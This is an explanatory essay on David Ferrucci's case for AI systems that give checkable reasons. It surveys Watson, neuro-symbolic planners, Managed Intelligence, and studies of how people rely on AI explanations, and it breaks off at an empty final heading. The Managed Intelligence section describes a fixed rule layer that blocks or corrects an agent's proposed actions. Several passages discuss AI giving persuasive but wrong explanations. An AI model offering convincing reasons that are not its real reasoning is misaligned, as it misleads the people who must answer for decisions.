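# David Ferrucci on AI as a Transparent Thought Partner for Human Decisions

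## What Ferrucci means by a thought partner, and why it must give reasons

David Ferrucci is an American computer scientist best known for leading the IBM team that built Watson, the question-answering system that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Since at least 2015 he has argued that AI used for serious decisions should be what he calls a thought partner, a system that gathers evidence, reasons with a person in dialogue, and helps that person explain and justify the answer. Most AI only delivers an answer, often a good one, for the user to accept or reject. Ferrucci thinks that is fine for some jobs and unacceptable for others, and he is concerned less with accuracy than with who can answer for the decision afterwards.

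In Life Stories' *Dave Ferrucci Interview*, from April 2024, Ferrucci recounts that he studied biology, walked out of a preparation class for the medical school entrance exam, and took a doctorate in computer science instead. After nearly two decades at IBM Research, he moved to the investment firm Bridgewater Associates in 2013, and in 2015 he founded Elemental Cognition to build software that could read, reason and discuss. By October 2025 he was chief technology and AI officer at Unqork, which sells companies a platform for building business applications. He traces his interest in this work to a summer programming class in high school, where it struck him that if he could describe how people think, a machine could do some of the thinking with him.

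### Rules, statistics and the black box

Programmers once built AI by writing rules by hand. In statistical learning, the method behind most of today's AI, they show a program many examples and let it find whatever pattern connects input to output. Ferrucci used pictures of sailboats and cars to explain this to Brian Uzzi, a professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, in Kellogg Insight's *Can Computers Make Us Better Thinkers?* (2015). A person labels each picture but doesn't tell the program to look for sails. After enough pictures, the program can sort new ones because it has found a mathematical function that turns pixels into the right label.

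A function can be as simple as a straight line that predicts weight from height, an example Ferrucci gave in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers. Neural networks, the type of program that dominates statistical learning, use far more complicated functions. These have enormous numbers of adjustable values, few of which individually correspond to anything a person would recognise. Engineers call such a system a black box because its users can see and score its outputs but cannot follow how it reached them. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots, learn to predict and generate language in the same general way, from huge quantities of text.

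In slides for a conference keynote, Ferrucci (2016) compared the two approaches on what he called a painfully simple decision, whether to wear galoshes on the walk to lunch. A program built on written rules asks whether it is raining and whether the path is covered, then recommends galoshes. When the user asks why, it answers that rain makes an uncovered path wet and that people wear galoshes on wet paths. If the user asks why again, it answers that galoshes protect shoes. A program trained on past observations also recommends galoshes, but its only reason is that people in similar situations wear them. With more columns of data (shoe size, the season, whether the Red Sox won), the user gets only an appeal to "intuition" and a record of being right more than 60% of the time.

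The comparison slightly favors the rules, since few people would trust anything at 60%, and a statistical program that was right 99 times in 100 would compare better. Ferrucci wants people to be able to ask a program "why" and discuss its answer, as they can with the rules, but he is not asking for a return to writing rules by hand. He concedes in the same slides that the galoshes theory fails when the rain has stopped but the path is still wet, and in the abstract of the *Philly ETE 2016 Keynote* he says that writing all of common sense down in formal terms is too slow and costly.

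### A friend who serves your values

When Uzzi remarked in their conversation that machine learning sounds cold, Ferrucci described the thought partner instead as a trusted friend who knows you personally and is brilliant at collecting and synthesising information. This friend helps you pursue your values, whatever they are, with greater clarity. So the partner has no say in what is worth wanting. The friend also gives explanations that the decision-maker can absorb, which Ferrucci told Kellogg Insight is different from finding a function between inputs and outputs.

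In an October 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Ferrucci described the exchange more exactly. The machine is more like the computer on *Star Trek* than a companion for small talk. It summarises what it has found, asks questions, works out the person's mental model of the problem and restates the material to fit. The person pushes back by asking what would follow if something were true, what evidence supports it and how it would change the decision. By then Ferrucci was also warier of friendship with a machine, saying that people who form an emotional bond with one become more likely to believe it even when it makes no sense. So the trust in "trusted friend" has to come from the quality of the machine's reasons, and warmth is, if anything, a risk.

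Part of this now exists. The 2016 slides include an imagined dialogue in which a machine explains stem cells to a programmer by comparing them to classes in Java, which are general templates that a programmer can specialise. Ferrucci noted at the time that no machine could do this, but any current chatbot can. In a 2026 Unqork podcast, he calls LLMs elegant and effective with language and says no one expected the field to accelerate this quickly. Fluent explanation at the listener's level therefore no longer distinguishes a thought partner from other software, so the idea now depends mainly on what Ferrucci means by understanding.

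### Prediction and understanding

Ferrucci thinks of intelligence in two ways. One is the ability to predict, which means learning a pattern from past data and getting the next case right more often than not. The other is the ability to explain how you did it so that others can follow, check and repeat it. He calls a machine that can only predict an "alien intelligence", though he doesn't mean this as an insult. Such a machine may beat every human at its task, and he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he expects machines to become better than people at predicting many things. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, found what he calls the Go function. He left open whether any person could comprehend that function or even talk about it.

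Ferrucci makes a practical case for wanting more than prediction in his interview with Ford. If someone says the next number in a series is 5 because the trend points there, a listener can only decide whether to trust them. Giving specific reasons for the answer lets the listener find any faulty step, fix it and apply the reasoning to a new problem.

For that to work, speaker and listener need what Ferrucci calls a framework, the shared concepts and assumptions people use to interpret a situation. Someone making sense of a political event will ask who took part, what they wanted, what resources they had and how much power they held over one another. His favourite example of a missing framework is his daughter's homework. She had read in her science book that water flowing over turbines creates electricity, and was then asked how electricity is produced. She could have answered correctly by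 copying the phrase, but she went to her father because she knew she had no idea what it meant.

Ferrucci believes that particular situations are effectively endless but frameworks are finite, so he thinks it is feasible to equip a machine with the frameworks. He does not assume that everyone shares the same ones. Two people with different political values can reason correctly from the same text to opposite conclusions, and he would want an AI to show them which assumptions lead to each conclusion. He uses "shared understanding" to mean that two parties have questioned each other enough to find that they interpret the problem in compatible terms. This requires the listener to ask questions and the speaker to adjust the explanation in response.

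An alien intelligence gets things right but cannot explain them. Ferrucci also worries about the reverse, a machine he calls the "super parrot", which explains fluently but has no interpretation that would survive critical questioning. Given enough data, it produces the sentences a person might say in similar circumstances. He said this three years before ChatGPT was released, and added that people often behave the same way.

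In the Turing test, a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a human's, and a good enough parrot could do that. Ferrucci instead proposes that a person and a machine probe each other repeatedly until the person is satisfied that their understanding is "shared enough that we can collaborate and produce answers together", and that the machine can help to explain and justify those answers. In a simpler version of the test, the machine passes if it can teach you something you did not really understand before.

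Unlike *Jeopardy!*, this test has no answer key, so it describes a goal better than it measures progress towards one. Ferrucci admits that nobody is sure how to establish how deeply two people understand each other, let alone a person and a machine, and that the verdict depends on how well the judge reasons. A large panel of judges helps only if it holds to some standard of logic, since crowds can also fall for a bad argument.

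### Who answers for the decision

Ferrucci thinks a thought partner must give reasons even if the alien intelligence gets more answers right. His argument starts from a judge passing sentence, an official setting policy and a doctor choosing a treatment, none of whom can make anyone understand what they are doing or why.

1. When a decision of this kind binds or harms someone, a person has to answer for it.
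2. To answer for it is to stand up in front of other people and convince them that it was a reasonable thing to do.
3. Nobody can do that for a decision whose logic they cannot follow.
4. So an adviser, human or machine, owes reasons to the person who will have to answer.

Ferrucci expects people to give reasons too. An employee who recommends launching a product today because of a good feeling has given the boss no basis for risking the company, however often the employee has been right before. A machine cannot literally owe anyone an explanation, so in practice that duty falls on the people who build it and the people who choose to use it. For a 2017 talk at MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Ferrucci asked whether statistical learning can enable people to "take reasoned responsibility for individual outcomes."

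People often answer for decisions based on logic they cannot follow, so the claim that nobody can is the weak point in Ferrucci's argument. A doctor whose patient dies of a drug's side effect can reply that the drug helped far more people than it hurt in trials, and most of us would accept that without asking how the drug acts on a cell. Ferrucci partly concedes this in the Unqork podcast, where he calls health care probabilistic and describes drugs that work 75% of the time and harm one or two patients in a hundred. Someone who followed a well-tested black box could likewise say that it errs less often than they do.

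That defence cannot provide a reason specific to the individual. A prisoner who is told that the board refused parole because people with similar records usually reoffend has learned only about other people. Ferrucci's answer to Fridman on this point was moral. Even if the statistics showed that men are more likely to be violent criminals, he said, we would still judge each man on the facts of his own situation, and we do so deliberately, out of respect for the individual. This seems a strong ground for demanding reasons in sentencing and parole. It is separate from accountability and applies to fewer decisions, since few people feel disrespected when their doctor picks a blood-pressure pill based on trial averages.

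In 2026 Ferrucci returned to the accountable person, this time in software development. He says on the Unqork podcast that AI has made code so easy to produce that everyone from kindergarten to CEOs can do it, and the bottleneck becomes "an accountable human" who can say what to trust and how the pieces fit together. He compares this to a few traffic cops who can manage drivers in golf carts but would be run over if the same drivers had Formula One cars. *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports on other business leaders discussing the same problem of how to manage and verify the output of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answering questions.

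Ferrucci's remedy has changed along with the job. In 2019, he held that the accountable person needed to understand the logic behind a decision. In 2026, he talks about guardrails, curated components and configuration rules that guarantee certain things about how an application will run, which is also what his employer sells. These limits let someone vouch for a system without following every line of its code. They are a sensible response to the large volume of code, but relying on them means accepting that people can answer for what they have bounded and tested as well as for what they understand.

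### The hospital case

Ferrucci's most heartfelt example is about his father, who went into cardiac arrest. The ambulance took a long time to arrive, and nobody resuscitated him right away. Doctors told Ferrucci that his father was brain dead. When he asked why, they gave what he describes as a purely statistical argument that under these conditions, with these four features, the chance was 98%. He asked them to establish that this particular brain was not functioning, and they replied that the statistics were how they made the decision. He refused to sign the do-not-resuscitate order. Ferrucci told the Lex Fridman Podcast that about 24 hours later his father was sitting up in bed with no brain damage.

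This is a son's account from memory, and the doctors might tell it differently. Brain death is permanent. In STAT's *Brain death doesn't always look like death*, a doctor recalls telling a family that it is not like a coma and that there is no coming back from it. A man who sat up the next day was therefore never brain dead. Either his father's doctors got the diagnosis wrong, or they said he would almost certainly not recover and Ferrucci remembers that as a diagnosis.

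Ferrucci concludes that the data behind the estimate did not adequately reflect the phenomenon, but the recovery alone cannot establish that. If 98% is right, two in every hundred patients with those four features are not brain dead, and a hospital that applies the rule to 50 such patients has about a 64% chance of meeting at least one of them. Their families are also the ones likely to talk about what happened. To learn whether the figure was wrong, someone would have to follow many patients with the same features. Ferrucci says nearly this later in the interview, when he calls for studies of how often direct evidence would have done better than the statistical rule.

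His better argument, which he put to the doctor, was that his father would die either way if the doctor was right, so they might as well do it Ferrucci's way. To illustrate the argument's strength with invented numbers, suppose that a patient who is not brain dead would live another ten years, or 3,650 days. Acting at once on the 98% estimate gives up a 2% chance of those years, or 73 days of life on average. Suppose too that waiting a day and examining patients directly would catch every such case. Waiting is then worthwhile if its burdens, including the use of the bed and staff and the family's distress, are equivalent to less than 73 days of life. If the examination catches only half of the cases, the threshold drops to about 36 days, which still seems high for one day in hospital. In an emergency, waiting can do more harm than good, and Ferrucci agrees that someone who has to decide very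 fast has no choice but to go with the statistics.

This reasoning, though, depends on accepting the 98% figure. It is a statistical argument for collecting more evidence, and a black box could use it equally well. The "deductive" proof that Ferrucci wanted was probably never available either, because bedside tests and scans also have error rates. The case supports a narrower point that is more useful to the idea of a thought partner. The doctors' rule was not a black box, because they told Ferrucci what it was based on. He could therefore see that it lacked any direct check on whether his father's brain was working. If a machine had reported only the 98%, he would have had much less to argue with.

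### The car that need not explain itself

Ferrucci does not think every AI system must give reasons. If driverless cars turn out to be ten times safer than human drivers but cannot explain what they are doing, he told Fridman, "I don't know that I care." Somebody would still have to decide who is liable after a crash, including whether the designers were negligent in the training data they gave the car. The designers could not excuse themselves by saying that this is just what it learned. But that question is about the product and is for its maker to answer, and the car does not need to explain each decision it makes while driving.

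Some tasks call for reasons, while others need only a good record. The stakes don't determine which tasks need reasons, since a car can kill just as a wrong treatment can. In the interview with Ford, Ferrucci divided AI by type of work. He said statistical methods do very well at perception (recognising things) and control (doing things), but struggle with knowing, by which he means building models of the world that people can discuss. This division separates the car from the judge, but it splits medicine, because reading an X-ray is perception and deciding what to do about it is not. On the Unqork podcast he sorts problems differently. Some, as in accounting, have an exact answer that ordinary code can find every time, and there he sees no excuse for tolerating a statistical system's errors. Others, such as predicting markets, are uncertain by nature. This distinction is useful for engineers,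 but it puts the car and the judge in the same group, because both deal with uncertain problems.

Ferrucci's examples fit better with a distinction he does not draw himself, between tasks where people agree on what counts as failure and can count it, and tasks where they do not. Everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, and cars cover enough miles to produce a crash rate. Someone must still establish that the cars are "ten times safer" on the roads where they will drive, and Ferrucci's complaint about the 98% was partly that he doubted anyone had done the equivalent work. No such count is available for criminal sentences, because people disagree about what a sentence is for. One person would assess a judge's record by reoffending, another by whether the punishment fitted the crime, and a good record on reoffending gives the second person no reason to accept the sentence.

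Many medical decisions involve both a measurable prediction and a value judgment. Doctors can count how many patients survive a treatment, so if a black box predicts survival better than they do, they can reasonably consider its predictions without an explanation. But whether six more months are worth the side effects depends on what the patient values.

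## The systems Ferrucci's teams built to give reasons

Ferrucci's team built Watson for a quiz show, where everyone can agree on which answers are wrong and count them, so Watson's track record mattered more than its reasons. His later systems give users much more reasoning to question, but they do this best when people can reduce the problem to written rules, which is possible for few of the decisions he worries about most.

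### Watson and WatsonPaths

For each *Jeopardy!* clue, Watson generated several hundred possible answers, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence for them. One program, for example, compared dates and ruled out Thoreau as the answer to a clue about a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, because Thoreau was born in 1817. A statistical model then combined the ratings into one confidence figure for each answer. On the Unqork podcast, Ferrucci says Watson was right about 75% of the time by the end, and that its confidence figures were real probabilities, so 70% of the answers given 70% confidence were correct. Watson could therefore calculate when buzzing in was worth the risk.

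People can use a figure this reliable to decide how much to bet on an answer, but it doesn't give them any reasoning to dispute. Watson's developers could see a bit more. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, they could see that Bolivia scored well on popularity because of a much-reported border dispute, while Argentina scored better on geography and on passages that matched the clue. These scores showed which evidence counted, but they didn't provide a chain of steps that a user could follow from the clue to Argentina.

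The missing steps became a problem when IBM applied Watson to medicine. Dice Insights' *IBM Making Watson Show Its (Medical) Work* (2013) quotes IBM's Eric Brown, who expected doctors to ask which sources Watson had consulted, what logic it had applied and what it had inferred. Ferrucci worked on IBM's response, which Lally, Bagchi and colleagues describe in *WatsonPaths* (2017). The team first asked medical experts how they solve exam questions about a patient. Many drew a graph leading from the symptoms to likely causes and then to a conclusion, so the team designed software to build the same kind of graph.

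One question describes a 63-year-old with a resting tremor, an unexpressive face and difficulty walking, and asks which part of the nervous system is most likely affected. WatsonPaths picks out the findings and asks Watson a small question about each, such as what causes a resting tremor. It adds Watson's answers to the graph, with Watson's confidence in each and the supporting passages. It also works backwards from the multiple-choice options, then calculates which option the whole graph supports best. In this case, the graph links the tremor to Parkinson's disease, and Parkinson's disease to the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain.

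On 500 new questions, WatsonPaths got 48.0% right, compared with 42.0% for Watson alone and about 20% for guessing. On the 156 that asked for a diagnosis, it got 64.1% right and Watson alone got 53.8%. Breaking a case into steps improved accuracy as well as helping the system give reasons. But the system was wrong on more than half of the full set, and a doctor would have had to notice which link in the graph was bad. Lally and colleagues wrote that the most important area for further work was an application in which users could challenge and correct the graph.

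### The plant by the window

Some of Elemental Cognition's early research used stories for young children. These are harder for a machine than they look, because they leave out most of what the reader already knows. In one, a girl called Zoey buys a mint plant and puts it near a sunny window. Explaining why she puts it there requires knowing that plants need light, which the story never mentions.

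Kalyanpur, Breloff and Ferrucci (2020), in *Braid*, describe a program that answers by building a proof backwards from the question. Where the proof needs a piece of common sense that nobody has written down, a neural network suggests one, after training on about 500,000 everyday explanations. These are the main steps in its proof about Zoey:

| Step | Confidence | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
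| Zoey bought the plant, so she has it | 1.0 | Definition written by hand |
| Because she has the plant, she wants it to be healthy | 0.8 | Neural network |
| The plant is near a window that gets light, so it gets light too | 0.7 | Neural network |
| A plant that gets plenty of light becomes healthy | 0.65 | Neural network |
| "Put" in the story means the same as "place" in the question | 0.9 | Neural word matching |

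This is close to what Ferrucci wants from a thought partner. A reader who thinks Zoey just liked how the plant looked there can reject the second step, and that correction can help retrain the network that produced the step.

Watson gave users a confidence score they could treat as a probability, but Braid does not. Braid ranks competing proofs by multiplying the confidences of their steps, and the five in the table multiply to about 0.33, which seems low for an explanation any five-year-old would accept. Kalyanpur and colleagues use this score for ranking and don't show that proofs scoring 0.33 are right a third of the time. On a small test of 50 questions about ten stories, Braid got 60% right, while the best existing systems got 38%.

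They also ran a test that bears on Ferrucci's belief that there are endless situations but a finite number of frameworks. The task was to choose the more plausible of two endings for a four-sentence story. The team labelled 350 stories by hand and arrived at 19 types, such as a pleasant surprise or persistence that led to success. One network then identified the type of story, and another chose the ending that fitted it. Together they were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a network that chose the ending directly. Extra training on everyday explanations raised the pair's score to 89.9%.

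Nineteen types were enough for very short stories, although the team calls the sorting "admittedly subjective". Braid's explanations also contain little detail. If a girl is nervous about a paintball trip and then laughs the whole time, Braid predicts that she loved it, and its reason is that the story is about someone happily changing her mind. Both the label and its link to the ending come from a neural network, so a user who asks "why" again gets no answer.

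Elemental Cognition later offered a research assistant called CORA. Of the company's products, it is the closest to the brilliant friend Ferrucci described, who collects and synthesises information. According to VentureBeat, CORA looks for evidence for and against each link in a chain of reasoning, and a brain tumour centre at Penn Medicine planned to use it to search for treatments. The article gives no results, so it is evidence of what Ferrucci wanted to build but not of how well CORA worked.

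### The LLM sandwich

The company's best-documented products handle problems whose rules already exist on paper, such as which courses a student needs for a degree. Chu-Carroll, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond LLMs*, a paper Ferrucci co-wrote, call the design an "LLM sandwich". LLMs handle the language on either side, and in the middle is a symbolic reasoning engine, software that derives answers by logic from explicitly written facts and rules. Engineers call such a combination a neuro-symbolic system. It works in four steps:

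1. A developer describes the rules in ordinary English, and an LLM helps to rewrite them in Cogent, a restricted form of English in which each sentence has one exact meaning.
2. A compiler, a program that translates between formal languages, turns the Cogent sentences into logic and points out errors and contradictions.
3. The engine searches for a plan that obeys every rule and does best on a stated goal, such as the shortest distance. If there isn't one, it identifies the rules that stand in the way.
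4. An LLM translates the user's requests for the engine and handles the conversation.

People can read and check each Cogent sentence separately, so a fares expert who can't program could still spot a mistake.

The airline alliance oneworld (2023) announced a planner of this kind for its round-the-world tickets. Human agents had been booking most of these trips because the rules are complicated and existing software often failed to guide customers to a valid trip. The alliance's fare rules allow one crossing of the Atlantic and one of the Pacific, and require travellers to keep moving in the same direction around the world, though they can usually double back within a continent. Qantas' *oneworld quick reference guide* (2024) adds that a trip must have between 3 and 16 segments and may include only one international departure from its starting country and one international arrival back there.

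Suppose a traveller asks to fly from London to Madrid, back to London for a wedding, then to New York, Tokyo and home to London. The LLM turns this into a list of five flights. The engine finds that the number of segments, the ocean crossings and the direction are all within the rules. It then counts two international departures from the United Kingdom, London to Madrid and London to New York, where the rule allows one. It also finds two arrivals. The engine reports the broken rule and the flights that break it, and the LLM explains this to the traveller.

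The traveller could repair the trip in at least two ways, by flying straight from Madrid to New York or by visiting Madrid at the end, between Tokyo and London. Both repairs leave one departure and one arrival, but the first means missing the wedding. The second lets the traveller be at home for the wedding only if it happens before the trip starts. Someone who can't accept either could buy the Madrid trip separately. The engine can work out which trips the ticket allows, leaving the traveller to decide what matters.

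The explanation is the real reason the engine rejected the trip, and the traveller can check it by counting flights. But if the traveller then asks why an airline would object to a stop at home, the engine can't answer, because the fare rules don't include a reason. In Ferrucci's galoshes example, the second "why" did get an answer about protecting shoes.

This matters little for a plane ticket and more for a prison sentence or a medical treatment, where people dispute the rules and nobody can write them all down in advance. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) describe symbolic systems as brittle when information is incomplete, and say that researchers have done little so far to build human-AI collaboration on neuro-symbolic methods.

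Some evidence suggests that the ticket planner helped customers. The alliance told PhocusWire that people were four times as likely to create a bookable trip with the planner as with the standard interface, but would not say how many had booked.

### The 2024 test against GPT-4

Chu-Carroll and colleagues compared three of the company's systems with GPT-4, then the leading LLM. They put the relevant business rules in GPT-4's instructions and asked it for the best plan that obeyed them.

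| Type of task | Number of tasks | GPT-4: valid plan | GPT-4: best possible plan | Company's system: valid and best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning staff to projects | 87 | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordering the cities on a round-the-world trip | 137 | 77% | 51% | 100% |
| Planning the rest of a degree | 40 | 10% | 10% | 100% |

GPT-4 did best on travel, but this was an easy version of the problem. The test left out dates and flights, and most trips are valid if the traveller finishes one continent before starting the next. When the team replaced the fare rules with that tip, GPT-4's score rose from 77% to 84%.

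GPT-4's explanations were worse than its travel plans. It recognised three-quarters of the invalid trips but was mostly wrong about which rule they broke. When the team asked it for a 16-by-16 sudoku grid, it correctly explained that each column must contain every symbol once, then gave as an example a column that repeated four symbols and left out the other twelve. It could state the rules fluently but not apply them, like the super parrot Ferrucci had described in 2019.

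The company's 100% is less impressive than it looks, because an engine that searches for plans that obey a set of rules will return plans that obey them. Writing the rules correctly is harder, and people had done that before the test began. Chu-Carroll and colleagues were also testing their own employer's products on the kind of problem those products are meant to solve, and they acknowledge that building such a system costs more than prompting an LLM. They checked the quality of the explanations only informally and did not measure whether users understood them.

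Another Elemental Cognition project had an LLM write the rules itself. In *LLM-ARC*, Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 translate each short logic problem into a program and write tests to check that the program matched the problem's meaning. A symbolic engine ran the tests and explained any failures, and GPT-4 tried again. The best version solved 88.3% of the problems, compared with 80.7% for a version of GPT-4 that was trained on the same kind of problem but had no engine.

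That is a clear gain, but well short of 100% on problems of fewer than ten sentences. Some of the trouble came from problems that used a word in two senses, such as a puzzle stating that vacuums suck, vampires suck and space is a vacuum. The team also warns that a program can pass all its tests without capturing what the person meant. The user would then get a valid proof, but for a different question from the one they asked.

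### How newer models plan

LLMs have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but in tests from 2026 they still often fail when a plan has to meet many requirements at once. In *PlanningBench* (2026), the best model, GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting, met 92.35% of the individual requirements but met all of them on only 63.17% of tasks. Small error rates add up, so a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of six requirements will meet all six only about 61% of the time.

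Budgets are a particular weakness. *TravelEval* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall in its tests, stayed within the traveller's budget in only 31.10% of cases, while two baseline methods managed 62.73% and 92.17%. In *TREK* (2026), GPT-5.6 did best, producing a fully workable trip for 46.2% of 533 solvable requests. It correctly refused 97.0% of the requests that no trip could satisfy. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what the best LLMs can do now.

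The *TREK* results also suggest that a symbolic engine would solve only part of the problem. GPT-5.6's trips were physically possible 86.3% of the time, but they met all of the traveller's needs, some of which the traveller had not spelled out, only 50.7% of the time. An engine can enforce a limit on flights or spending only after someone has written it down. Discovering unstated needs takes a good conversation, which is the LLM's job in the sandwich.

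Ferrucci now recommends using LLMs to write more of the exact part too. He says on the Unqork podcast that for half the problems people give LLMs, they should ask the LLM to help write ordinary code that solves the problem. If current LLMs can write reliable rules for an engine, they would remove much of the work of building the sandwich. Somebody would still have to check that the rules capture what people want, and a language like Cogent, which non-programmers can read, could be more useful for that than it was in 2024.

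### Managed Intelligence

At Unqork, Ferrucci applies a similar division of labour to AI agents. On the company's podcast, he says LLMs are good at searching quickly through many options, but a fixed process should take over when it is time to act. When people ask him what happens if AI takes down the electrical grid, he answers that we shouldn't give it control of the grid.

Ferrucci also notes how far businesses have lowered their standards. Some of Watson's customers objected to a system that reported 70% confidence, and one person told him to stop talking about probability and make it right every time. He says businesses now let agents run important processes even though nobody can tell them the probability that any of it will work.

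*Managed Intelligence* (Landon, 2026), a company report of a talk by Ferrucci, describes his solution. An agent proposes an action, and a separate layer of software checks it against rules the business must not break, such as legal requirements, formulas and internal policies. If the action would break a rule, the layer blocks or corrects it. Because the layer works by fixed rules, persuasive but mistaken output from an LLM can't override it. Landon gives no test results, and the protection depends on the quality of the rules and of the information the layer receives.

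Managed Intelligence seems mainly to enforce rules. In the ticket planner, the engine finds the plan, so its rules and goals explain the result. With Managed Intelligence, the agent chooses the action, and the rules only limit its choices. Suppose an insurer's rules require a person to approve any payment above $10,000. If an agent tries to pay a $12,000 claim, the layer can block the payment and cite the rule. If the agent rejects a valid $3,000 claim and no rule covers the case, the layer lets the rejection through, and a customer who asks why can learn only that it broke no rules.

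Ferrucci is still pursuing explanations as managing director of the Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI, which promises on its website "correct answers with clear, logical explanations" from a reasoning engine combined with LLMs. An insurer could use an engine like that to decide claims as well as check them, if the insurer could write down what makes a claim valid. Where it can't, Managed Intelligence helps the accountable person show that the agent stayed within sensible limits, but that person still has to find a reason to give the customer.

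## What experiments show about people who decide with AI explanations

In 2019, Ferrucci said that people should be able to follow how an intelligent machine reached its answer. Lex Fridman objected that humans mostly just tell stories. On that view, a machine would only need to tell a story about its reasoning, "real or not", that convinced the listener.

Ferrucci conceded most of this. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he replied that even a mathematical proof has to convince other mathematicians, who have sometimes studied one for a long time before agreeing that it proved anything. He accepted that a convincing explanation could still be wrong. If listeners are bad at following logical steps or weighing probabilities, he said, "collectively, we're not gonna do well." He also warned about emotional bonds with machines, which would make their judgment even worse. He compared machines to giant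 megaphones that can tailor a message to each audience's biases. He hoped a thought partner would instead break arguments down and get people to think harder about them.

Ferrucci's proposal therefore depends on how well ordinary people judge reasons, which researchers can test. If he is right, people who see an AI's reasons should decide better than people who see only its answer. Ideally they should also decide better than either the AI or people alone, since otherwise leaving one of them out would be more accurate. Elemental Cognition's 2024 test against GPT-4 didn't measure how users decided, but other researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI.

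### Overreliance

Reasons can help and harm the same person, depending on whether the AI is right. Overreliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no loan decisions and gets 70 right. These invented figures show how one person might respond to three kinds of advice:

| | Answer only | Answer with persuasive reasons | Answer with reasons the person can check |
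|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's right answers | 60 of 70 | 67 of 70 | 67 of 70 |
| Accepts the AI's wrong answers | 18 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 83% | 33% |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 72 | 87 |

Persuasive reasons leave the total at 72, because the person accepts seven more right answers and seven more wrong ones. An experiment that reported only total accuracy would show no effect. Ferrucci's thought partner needs to give reasons that people can check, so that they accept more good advice and less bad advice.

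### Reading an AI's reasons

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked for this effect in 1,626 online workers. In earlier studies that credited explanations with improving decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. Bansal's team chose questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for the logic questions.

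On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either, at 89%. Those who also saw the highlighted words reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on this task or the other two. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as the persuasive reasons in the table did.

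The logic questions closely match Fridman's objection. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones, all in the same tone. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it that was unrelated to how the AI had chosen. The team also tried showing an argument for the AI's second choice whenever the AI was unsure, a small step towards exposing the assumptions behind each conclusion. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

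In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations written by an LLM also made people rely more on its answers, both right and wrong. When the LLM was wrong and gave an explanation without sources, people answered correctly only 17.2% of the time. People who saw an explanation were less likely to ask a follow-up question, which is a difficulty for Ferrucci because his thought partner only works if people keep asking why.

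The result most favorable to Ferrucci's view comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave LSAT questions to 80 people, 20 in each of four groups, with advice from GPT-5 that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, less than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer. People who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%. They accepted 89% of the right answers and corrected 48% of the wrong ones, compared with 63% and 28% in the answer-only group.

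Here the reasons helped people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. But the groups were small, and because no group worked without AI, the experiment doesn't show whether the advice was better than none. People who read expert arguments taken from Bansal's study scored only 55.5%. One possible reason, which Cohen's team did not test, is that an LLM that gets a logic question wrong leaves its faulty step visible, while an expert who sets out to defend a wrong answer hides it.

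The benefit disappeared when the same researchers used visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. They asked 27 people to answer alone, then showed them the AI's answer, and then an explanation, which was either text written by an LLM or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. The answer barely changed their confidence, while the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. A reader can check a written argument against a written question, but checking a paragraph or a heatmap against a grid of shapes takes nearly as much work as solving the puzzle.

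### When a person adds anything

Reviews that pool many experiments give a better idea of what usually happens. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (measured by Hedges' g), but 0.23 lower than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

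In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers, and got a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it if scores follow a bell curve. The combination again did worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 54 experiments allowed that comparison.

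This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That is encouraging for Ferrucci, but the evidence is limited because the finding compares different studies, and those that included explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. The gains are also measured against people without AI, so they don't show how much the explanations helped beyond the AI's answer alone.

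In the 2024 review, it mattered more whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. The combination usually beat both when people were more accurate, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. One experiment found both patterns with the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

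This fits Ferrucci's warning about listeners who reason badly, and it is a problem for his proposal. He wants a thought partner to help people with problems they find hard, which are the ones where they are least able to spot a bad reason. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the one with the hotel reviews.

### Arguing with the AI

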